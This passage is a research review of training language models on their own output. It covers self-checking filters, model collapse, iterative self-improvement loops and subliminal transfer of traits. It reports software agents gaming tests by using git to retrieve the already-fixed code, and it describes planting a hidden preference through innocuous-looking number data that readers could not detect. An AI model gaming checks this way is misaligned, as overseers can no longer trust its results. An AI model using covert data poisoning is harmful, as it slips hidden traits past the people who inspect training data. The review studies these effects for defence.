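Model f writes the answers, model g checks them, and J is the average score. In the first example above, the gap is 75 − 40 = 35 points. The relative gap divides this by the 60 points left to gain, which gives 58%. The full definition computes this ratio for each prompt and then takes the average. If training reproduces the filtered data to within an error ε, the next model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

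Developers can measure the gap before training, which separates the value of the check from other effects of fine-tuning. When Song and colleagues trained two of their models on self-checked mathematics answers, the models scored higher than the filtered data they had learned from. The models had learned to put the answer in the required format, which would have looked like better reasoning in an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

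The researchers measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. Almost no checking method gave the smallest models a positive gap on mathematics problems, although these models solved some of the problems. When models reasoned before scoring an answer, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, the gap widened with a stronger checker and narrowed with a stronger writer, whose mistakes are harder to spot. NVIDIA's difficulty in finding a strong enough judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra fits this pattern.

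A task that is easy for people to check may still be too hard for a model to check. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku much faster than they can solve one. Yet even on small four-by-four puzzles, most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions. The exception was Qwen-2 72B, which had 8.8% of its solutions right before filtering and about 26% after. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked sudoku, so only the largest models can work out how to check a sudoku.

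Requiring an answer to pass three kinds of check instead of one helped a little. For Qwen-2 72B, the gap was 2.5 points with the best single check and 3.7 points with all three.

### Checking facts

Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than one point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either, and thinking for longer won't supply it.

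In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences that stated them. Every model learned to recognize a fact before it could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while the ability to recognize them declined more slowly. A model can therefore be better at recognizing a fact than at producing it when it has half learned or half forgotten that fact.

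The same pattern appeared in commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. By the selection formula, keeping only the answers it accepts would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 87%.

That figure is almost certainly too high for self-training, because the researchers supplied the altered scores. A model is more likely to accept its own wrong answer, because it already rates that answer as plausible. This probably explains much of the difference from the trivia result, where the models checked answers they had written themselves.

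Davidson and colleagues also changed the answer to each invented fact and continued training. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed some signs of this with weekly music charts. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later. A model used as a filter may therefore let outdated facts through even if it no longer states them.

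Using a smaller version of a model to save money makes this kind of filtering less reliable. The smaller commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones, and accepting a false statement does more harm than rejecting a true one when another model will be trained to imitate the data.

### Sharpening

If a model checks its own work without tests or an answer key, no new information enters the loop. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer an explanation of how it can improve anyway. They call the process sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability toward the answers that it rates highest itself:

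new answer to x ≈ the y with the highest r(y|x)

The self-reward r can be a written judgement, a majority vote among several answers, or ln π(y|x), the log-probability of the whole answer. Most of the theory uses the log-probability, as does the later analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*.

A model writes one token at a time, so it can miss its most probable complete answer even if it chooses the most probable token at each step. For example, an answer might begin with "Suppose", which has a probability of 0.6, or "Let", which has 0.4. After "Suppose", the best continuation has a probability of 0.5, so the whole answer has 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After "Let", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Starting with the more probable word therefore leads to the less probable answer. Finding the most probable complete answer can require an impractically large search,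 but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Sharpening does the search during training so that the model can later produce the answer directly.

The method works only if the desired answer turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues express this as a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*|x)

where y* is the model's most probable answer. If that answer has a probability of one in 20 on every prompt, C is 20. If it has a probability of one half on half the prompts and one in 1,000 on the others, C is 501, so the prompts with poor coverage dominate. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Drawing many answers and fine-tuning on the best comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores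 unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C, but only under additional assumptions about the model.

Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and fine-tuned the model on the most probable one. In relative terms, this improved the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 19% on a set of mathematics problems and 12% on logic questions, compared with choosing the most likely token at each step. The gain was only 2% on easier mathematics problems.

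Probability is a crude guide to an answer's quality. Every extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, so rewarding probability favors short answers. When researchers selected GPT-3.5's most probable answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell because the shortest answers skipped the reasoning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning with many kinds of reward derived from the model itself also makes the model favor its likeliest answers more strongly, which can reinforce confident errors.

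### Self-checking compared with true answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model loses by relying on its own checks. The researchers used puzzles with exactly one solution, about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Google's Gemma 3 models solved puzzles with two or three people and judged their own solutions several times. The researchers trained each model to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected, then tested it on puzzles with two to eight people. For comparison, they repeated the training using the true solutions, instead of the model's own judgments, to decide which answers were right. In another variant, the model revised the solutions it had rejected and was trained to prefer the accepted revisions over the originals.

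| Gemma 3 model | Before training (%) | Own checks (%) | Own checks and revision (%) | True answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Training with its own checks gave the 4-billion-parameter model about 62% of the gain it got from training with true answers. A second stage of training on harder puzzles did not make up for the errors in those checks. It raised the model's accuracy to 44.8%, but the same two stages with true answers raised it to 53.3%, so the model again got about 62% of the gain.

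The smallest model gained almost nothing from its own checks, which is broadly consistent with the generation-verification gap. Its revisions often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. The 12-billion-parameter model did nearly as well with its own checks as when trained on true answers, which is the best evidence here for self-checking in capable models. The comparison somewhat favors self-checking, though, because the version trained on true answers did not revise its solutions.

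The results also support the sharpening account. After one round of self-checking, the models solved more puzzles on the first try, but their chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 tries barely changed. Training had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, without adding many new ones.

Gains were smaller on general reasoning problems, many of which had no answer that could be checked automatically. Training on 20,000 such problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning, although the training problems also differed from the test problems.

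Lee and Liang got larger gains without true answers by using a much stricter check. Qwen3-4B judged whether each of its own solutions matched the question, had sound facts and logic, and was correct. In their final setup, its scores rose by 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in coding. They did not train a comparison model on true answers, so it is unclear how much better the model could have done with them.

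### What filters remove by accident

The Llama Team could not check some of Llama 3's coding data by running the code, because users might have asked for a sketch of a program or a small edit to a larger one. The team instead had earlier versions of Llama 3 give each answer one point for correct code and one for good style, and kept only answers with both points. Benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts, whose answers were least likely to earn both points.

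Even a perfect check shifts the data toward easy prompts. Suppose a dataset has 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and the model answers 80 of the easy prompts and 10 of the hard ones correctly. The check keeps only those 90 correct answers, so hard prompts fall from 50% of the data to 11%. This is consistent with the finding that losing correct solutions does almost no harm, because Zhou and colleagues spread their losses across all the problems, whereas Llama 3's filter removed whole problems.

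The Llama Team solved this by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this balance between quality and difficulty gave the best results. Developers can also draw more answers to hard prompts, but that works only if the model sometimes answers them correctly.

Strict checks can also leave too little data. Lee and Liang repeated each of their three checks up to five times and required every verdict to be favorable. If a correct solution passes a single judgement 95% of the time, and the judgements are independent, it passes all 15 only 46% of the time (0.95^15). Making the check stricter could therefore hurt when there were few candidate solutions per question, but with eight candidates, five repetitions gave the best results in mathematics. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar effect. It gained 3.6 points when at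 least 60% of its repeated judgements had to agree, and nothing when the requirement was 80%.

For agents, which take many steps to complete a task, a check on the final result also misses how the agent got there. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes filters that NVIDIA applied to whole sessions in which other companies' models repaired software. Besides excluding sessions with leftover debugging commands, endless edits or no test runs, NVIDIA removed a session if:

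- it did not end with a valid submission;
- the model spent most of its turns reading and searching but rarely edited anything;
- many of its calls to tools were malformed;
- it used certain commands of git, the system that stores a project's history, such as those that download other versions of the code.

These rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they measure only signs of good work and can sometimes be wrong. A difficult bug may require a lot of reading before a single edit, so the rule against too much searching could remove hard problems, as Llama 3's code filter did.

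The git rule guards against agents passing the tests without solving the problem. The software came from real projects whose developers had already fixed the bugs, so an agent that could reach a later version could copy the fix. When NVIDIA later trained a software specialist with reinforcement learning, it prevented this in the environment itself. It deleted all later versions from the agent's copy of the project, so that no recovery command could restore them, and blocked commands that would download them again.

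## Whether quality keeps rising over repeated rounds

Checking model output can make one round of training on it worthwhile, but more rounds are not necessarily better. Even with checking, scores usually rise for two or three rounds and then level off or fall. If the output isn't checked, repeated rounds make models steadily worse unless the developer keeps enough human data in the training data.

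### How variety disappears

Model collapse is easiest to follow in a model so simple that it is only a bell curve, with a mean and a variance σ². In each round, a researcher draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the distances come out slightly too small:

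E[σ²_(t+1)] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²_t

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per round. After 100 rounds, about 37% of it is left (0.99^100).

The curve also drifts. Each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount with variance σ²_t/n, and nothing corrects these errors because the original data are gone. After 100 rounds, the expected squared distance from the original mean is 63% of the original variance, which equals the variance the curve has lost.

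Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the variance formula and keeps the expected variance constant. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. If each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, the average factor is 1, but one round of each multiplies the variance by 0.75. Most chains therefore shrink, while a few with enormous variance keep the average constant.

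Words and facts disappear in a similar way. If an item has probability q, a sample of n items misses it with probability (1 − q)^n. For an item that should appear once on average, this is about 37%, however large the sample. A model that only copies frequencies will never produce the missing item again. Shumailov and colleagues show that when a series of such models each train on the previous one's output, they end up repeating a single item forever, and each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. A real language model gives some probability to phrases it has never seen, so a lost phrase can still reappear.

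The bell curve shrinks more slowly when the samples are larger. With n samples per round, it loses half its variance in about 0.69n rounds, or nearly 700,000 rounds for a million samples. Larger samples protect rare content less, because even a huge dataset contains many things that appear only once or twice.

Developers often lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and this speeds up the loss of variety. A temperature of 0.9 multiplies a bell curve's variance by 0.9 in every round, whatever the sample size, so about 35% of the variance is left after ten rounds. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also warn that low temperatures remove rare content from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

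### Language models without a filter

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then prompted the model with each 64-token stretch of the training text and had it generate the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations.

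Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when the researchers kept none of the original text. The damage was minor when they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at every generation, although these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled facts about churches. Given the same passage, the fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more that it would almost never have produced, so the chain was losing variety and adding errors at the same time. Penalizing repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment.

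The method may have affected the speed of this decline. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so produces less varied text than ordinary sampling. But they started from real Wikipedia passages every time, which should have slowed the decline.

Further training changes a model whatever the data, so a decline across generations is not necessarily caused by synthetic text. Gupte, Cai and colleagues separated the two effects in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). They trained five generations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, open models with 160 million and about 2 billion parameters, entirely on text from the previous generation. For each model, they also trained a control lineage for the same number of steps on the same amount of text, but used fresh human-written text for each generation.

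By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The Pythia control's own perplexity rose from 23.2 to roughly 30, so a comparison with the starting model would have given a ratio of about 2.75 and overstated the effect of synthetic text.

The larger model degraded less, whereas Xie and Hu conclude in their review that larger models tend to amplify collapse. Gupte and colleagues compared only two models, from different families, and trained each lineage only once, so their result can't establish how size affects collapse.

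The models in the same experiment also changed internally. Researchers study a model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break it down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. An autoencoder trained on the first model described each later generation less accurately. Briefly retraining it restored most of the accuracy. In Pythia, however, single features still identified concepts less well, because the information had spread across more of them. In Gemma, an early layer hardly changed and a late layer changed a great deal, but retraining restored the autoencoder's accuracy on both. A tool for inspecting one generation therefore needs testing again on the next, even if it still appears to reconstruct the model's activity well.

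### Keeping the old data

In these experiments, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if the developer keeps the old data and adds the new text to it.

Suppose a model only has to estimate one number, and a single batch of data gives an estimate whose error has variance v. If every generation learns only from its predecessor's batch, each adds a fresh error to the errors it inherits. If the developer keeps every batch, the newest one makes up only 1/t of the data in round t, so it moves the estimate by only 1/t of its error. The variance it adds is then v/t². After t rounds, the totals are:

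replacing old data: t · v

keeping old data: v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds (π²/6) · v, or about 1.64v

Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. They proved that the error grows with every round if each model's output replaces the earlier training data, but stays below π²/6 times the first model's error if the output is added to that data. They also pretrained sequences of language models on text, and again found that replacing the data led toward collapse while adding to it avoided collapse.

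In the example, accumulating data prevents collapse but does not improve the model. After ten rounds, the error is 10v with replacement and 1.55v with accumulation, whereas ten batches of real data would have reduced it to 0.1v. The nine synthetic batches therefore added no information and did some harm, and the developer had to pay for training on ten times as much text.

Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they keep their old web pages and books when a new model comes out. But the guarantee against collapse depends on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) analyzes maximum likelihood training when synthetic data is gradually added to the original data. Under standard statistical assumptions, the model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even if the original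 data stay in the training set.

Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the word used for at least four outcomes in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniformly random, and the exaggeration of flaws from earlier models. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. Their claim is easier to reconcile with the accumulation results if "collapse" refers to a limited loss of quality, which a developer might accept, rather than error that keeps growing.

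### One real example per round

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) found that adding one outside example in every round of training can prevent collapse in exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. A chain of 1,000 rounds therefore needs 1,000 outside examples. In June 2026, Live Science reported the finding more broadly, saying that a single human-made data point can prevent collapse even if all the other training data come from AI.

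Adding real data in each round can keep models from permanently losing a possible outcome. If each model learns to predict coin tosses only from tosses generated by its predecessor, a sample may eventually be all heads, and every later model will then predict only heads. If each round also includes one real toss, tails will sooner or later come up and regain a positive probability.

The coin also shows how little this achieves. Jangjoo and colleagues derive how often the chain visits each possible model in the long run:

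p(θ) ∝ e^(−2m · KL(q ‖ θ))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, q is the true distribution, m is the number of real examples per round, and KL is the divergence used in distillation. The number of synthetic examples does not appear, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the influence of the real ones.

For a coin whose true chance of heads is h, this becomes a distribution over the model's estimate p:

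density of p ∝ p^(2mh − 1) · (1 − p)^(2m(1 − h) − 1)

With a fair coin and one real toss per round, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so in the long run the model's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The single real toss keeps the chain from getting stuck, but the estimate gives no useful information about the coin. Accuracy requires many more real tosses. With 50 per round, the estimate typically stays within about five percentage points of the truth.

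Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior (a preference, built into training, for certain parameter values) can also prevent collapse in some models. In others, it doesn't prevent collapse without outside data. Even where it works, it pulls the model toward the designer's assumptions, which may be wrong. The researchers caution that their proof relies on classical statistics, which allows for far fewer parameters than large neural networks have.

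*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes another approach, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with great confidence. These tokens are the common patterns that repeated training on model output tends to exaggerate. Models trained this way still declined, but they tolerated more than 2.3 times as high a share of synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse.

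According to Live Science, no deployed AI system has suffered model collapse. That fits with developers' practice of filtering model output and keeping human data. It is weaker evidence against the early stage of collapse, in which a model loses rare content, because an ordinary benchmark could easily miss that loss.

### Rounds with a filter

Developers select outputs to raise quality, not just preserve it. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA ran three rounds of its reward-aware preference training. The model's score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, was 8.21 after the first round, 8.31 after the second and 8.22 after the third. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 91.1 to 91.8 and then to 92.3.

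These changes are small. GSM8K has about 1,320 test questions, so a single score near 92% has a standard error of about 0.75 points. Performance in mathematics probably improved a little over the three rounds, but the conversation scores show no clear trend.

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared several such loops under similar conditions in *Better, Faster*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The models then wrote solutions to several thousand more questions with known answers. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

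| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (one attempt per question, keep if correct) | 62.45 | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 |
| ReST-EM (ten attempts, keep all correct ones) | 62.45 | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 |
| IRPO (train on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions) | 62.45 | 66.43 | 67.96 | 68.00 |
| HSIR with fine-tuning | 62.45 | 69.16 | 70.68 | 71.33 |
| HSIR with preference pairs | 62.45 | 70.86 | 72.16 | 73.35 |

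HSIR is the researchers' own method. Every loop made most of its progress in the first round. ReST-EM, for example, gained 4.70 points in round one, 1.87 in round two and 0.71 in round three.

Zhong and colleagues continued some of the loops to five rounds with the smallest model on MedQA. STaR and ReST-EM improved at first and then declined. HSIR kept improving, but by less each round, and the researchers take this as a sign that self-improvement has an upper limit.

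Simple arithmetic helps to explain the pattern. If a model solves a problem one time in five, ten attempts will produce at least one correct solution 89% of the time. That chance falls to 10% for a problem it solves one time in 100. The first round therefore collects solutions to most of the problems the model can solve fairly often, and later rounds can add only those that training has made it more likely to solve. Even the 7-billion-parameter model left more than 500 of the medical questions unsolved. Easy problems also make up a growing share of the training set, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that overfitting to them causes the eventual decline.

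HSIR is designed to recover some of the hard problems. When a failed solution mentions the correct answer, the method cuts the reasoning off at that point and prompts the model to answer. It also removes repetitive solutions. Of the medical questions that the models had failed ten times, nearly 70% had at least one failed solution that mentioned the correct answer. But MedQA questions have only four options, so reasoning that considers several of them will often mention the right one by chance. Some of the recovered solutions probably contain lucky guesses like those that passed STaR's original filter.

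### Whether repetition itself helps

More rounds also mean more attempts, and the extra attempts alone might explain the gains. Zhong and colleagues tested this by comparing RFT, which drew all 30 attempts from the starting model and trained once, with ReST-EM, which drew ten in each of three rounds. Both methods used the same questions, answer key and starting model, and trained afresh from the same base model.

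RFT scored 67.42, only slightly more than the 67.15 that ReST-EM reached after one round with a third of the attempts. After three rounds, ReST-EM scored 69.73. Drawing attempts from an improved model therefore raised the score about 2.3 points more than drawing the same number from the original one. ReST-EM also used a smaller training set, with 54,000 examples in its last round compared with 132,000 for RFT. This is good evidence that repeated rounds can improve a model more than a single large round, at least for the first few rounds.

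ReST-EM kept most of its first-round gain when the researchers replaced the answer key with the model's most common answer to each question, improving by 3.85 points instead of 4.70. They did not test this over several rounds, where wrong majority answers could build up.

### Better on one test, worse on another

A loop can also improve the skill it trains while weakening others. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K with IRPO and tested it on medical questions after every round.

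| Round | School mathematics, trained (%) | Medical questions, not trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.4 | 52.6 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 91.9 | 41.3 |

Between the first round and the third, the model lost 11 points on medicine. A developer who looked only at the mathematics score would have missed this harm. With HSIR, the medical score stayed between 53.4 and 53.6, so the loss is not inevitable.

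Wu, Li and Liu named this problem "self-improvement reversal" in 2025. They found that models could keep improving on benchmarks while giving less varied answers and getting worse at unfamiliar kinds of problem. Like unfiltered collapse, this involves a loss of variety, but the filter keeps the main score from showing it.

### Plateaus with a reliable checker

An imperfect check can let the same kind of error build up round after round. If that were the only reason loops stall, a loop with a check that never accepted a wrong answer would not stall. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with almost such a check. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrites mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software verifies every step. The aim is to make correct proofs shorter, split them into more separate parts, or reduce the number of outside results they name.

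In each round, the model wrote several versions of every proof, and the researchers trained it to prefer valid versions that scored better. They mixed in data from earlier rounds to prevent collapse. The scores below show the average improvement per proof on new theorems, using the best of 16 attempts. Each row comes from a separately trained lineage.

| Aim | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
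|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps removed | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Separate parts added | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Named results removed | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

Two of the scores peaked in the third round and one in the second. Lean rejects false proofs, so they can't explain this. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the most common and useful ways to rewrite a proof, which left later rounds with fewer new ideas and noisier examples. A model can therefore still run out of reachable solutions even when the check is sound.

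The model also began to attempt riskier rewrites. When it tried to name fewer outside results, it produced a valid rewrite for 75% of theorems before training and 46% after two rounds. But the share of theorems with a rewrite that was both valid and better rose from 4% to 11%. A developer might welcome this trade-off if a program can reject the invalid rewrites, but not if a user has to find them.

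### A loop with new data

The loops above reused the same problems in every round, but Meta had a constant supply of new conversations from its social chatbots, which let users talk to invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of the chatbots' underlying model, starting from Llama 3.1.

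After releasing a version of the model, Meta sampled its conversations with users. It removed near-duplicates and limited each character to 3% of the data so that popular ones would not dominate. Human annotators compared the model's answers, rewrote poor ones, and marked phrases that it repeated across conversations. Meta trained reward models on these judgements and used these models to select new answers and guide reinforcement learning. For every version, it rebuilt the set of selected answers from recent conversations.

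Meta tested the eight publicly released versions in week-long experiments that gave the new model to randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement compared with the baseline. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. Over the project, the rate at which the model followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

This run of success is longer than any in the closed loops, plausibly because of the new data. Each version was used in situations that earlier versions had not encountered, and people supplied new judgements about them. But Meta did not train a parallel series of versions without the new data, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Engagement is also a narrow measure of quality, since people may talk longer to a chatbot because they enjoy its company more or because they find it harder to stop. Even with this human input, one of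 the eight versions did not produce the hoped-for gain.

### What a better release proves

Quality changes much more between releases than between rounds, but the causes are much harder to identify. Meta used Llama 2 to help select Llama 3's training data, but it also increased the computation and pretraining text so much that Llama 3's improvement can't count as evidence that using earlier models to train later ones raises quality.

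To measure the earlier model's contribution, a developer would have to change only the source of the model-made data. Let Q(B, D) be the quality of a model trained from base B on data D. The benefit of replacing data from the older model with data from the newer one is then

Q(B, D_new) − Q(B, D_old)

To test whether quality rises from one round to the next, a developer would have to keep the prompts, human data, filter, amount of training and final tests the same. The developer should also count the computation used to write the data, and repeat the training several times because small gains can arise by chance. Another run on an equal amount of new human data would show whether model-written data was the best use of the budget.

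One such comparison may not be enough, because the value of the data can depend on the base model. Suppose the four possible combinations gave these scores:

| | Data from old model | Data from new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 60 | 63 |
| New base model | 70 | 76 |

The new data raises the old base model's score by three points and the new one's by six. If a company announces only the rise from 60 to 76, outsiders can't work out either of these gains.

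Researchers have run parts of this experiment on a small scale. Gupte and colleagues compared synthetic text with human text after equal amounts of training, but without a filter. Zhong and colleagues compared one large round with three smaller ones, using the same base model, questions and number of attempts. DeepSeek trained the same V2.5 model on two kinds of reasoning data, and the FineWeb researchers compared filtered and unfiltered web text at equal training length. Neither Meta's Llama 3 report nor NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 report includes the full comparison for a release.

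Even in a well-controlled loop, much of the success may come from an outside model. Zhong and colleagues varied the source of the 1,000 reasoning examples used to prepare their 3-billion-parameter model, then ran one round of ReST-EM on medical questions.

| Author of the first 1,000 examples | Before the round (%) | After the round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.0 | 55.2 |
| A smaller Qwen2.5 model | 42.5 | 47.2 |
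| The model itself, shown three examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 48.7 | 49.8 |

The model gained 1.1 points with its own examples and 6.2 with DeepSeek-R1's. It started from almost the same score in both cases, and the method, questions and answer key were the same. Most of the apparent self-improvement therefore depended on a thousand examples from a much stronger model.

For a major release, the full comparison would require repeating an expensive pretraining run, but a developer could first test the data on small models. For instance, Meta could have measured what Llama 2 contributed as a filter by having Llama 1 and Llama 2 label the same web pages, then training two otherwise identical small models, one on the pages Llama 1 selected and the other on the pages Llama 2 selected.

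## Which traits pass from one model to its successors

The Llama Team could find and delete apologies and emojis in Llama 3's training data because they were visible in the text. But a student model can also pick up a trait from data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues, who described this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026, call it subliminal learning.

### A preference hidden in numbers

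Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the steps of the basic experiment:

1. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
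4. The researchers fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student's answers often mention the teacher's favorite far more than they did before training. In Nief and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-7B and its default system prompt, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

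*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in Cloud and colleagues' number experiments removed 23% to 38% of the data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

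### The argument from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher did, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher can't make the student worse at what the teacher was trained to do, whatever data the student is trained on.

Suppose the teacher's training changed the shared parameters by a small amount Δ_T. On a number prompt, this changes the teacher's output by J·Δ_T, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. The student then takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's:

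Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · (J · Δ_T)

Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J · Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, even when the prompt is not about cats.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the teacher's training changed them by (2, 1), which made the teacher favor cats. On a number prompt, the output rises with the first parameter and falls with the second, so J is (1, −1) and the teacher's output rises by 2 − 1 = 1. The student copies this rise by moving in the direction (1, −1). This moves its second parameter opposite to the teacher's change, but the dot product of the student's direction and the teacher's change is still positive, 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so the student favors cats slightly more.

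The argument requires J to be the same for both models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), which gives a more formal version, ensures this by assuming that teacher and student have identical initial parameters. If their initial parameters differ, the student may match the same numbers through a change unrelated to cats.

The proof covers a small training step and doesn't establish how far the student will move. It also fits some kinds of training better than others. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2026) considers the effect unsurprising when a student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, but harder to explain when it learns only from the numbers the teacher generated. The paper traces the effect to what it calls divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses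 Modalities* (2026) recounts that leaving these positions out of training mostly removes the effect.

The link between a number and an animal seems to be an accident of how one model was trained. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favorite animals without a teacher model. To produce a preference for elephants, they trained on uniformly random numbers but skipped those they calculated would push the model away from elephants. The most effective numbers differed even between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds, so a person or another model reading the list would have little chance of spotting them.

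### Which preferences transfer

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a way to predict which traits will pass. They measured how a system prompt about an animal shifts a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads:

v = average over prompts x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h is the activation. Adding v to an ordinary model's activations, which researchers call steering, can produce the preference without the prompt. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifted its activations in a direction close to v. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the behavior, so v explains much of the effect but not all.

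They then tested 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering Qwen2.5-7B nor subliminal learning produced the preference. Across all 16, the correlation between steering success and subliminal learning success was 0.75. This suggests that a trait is more likely to pass if the model has a strong internal representation of it.

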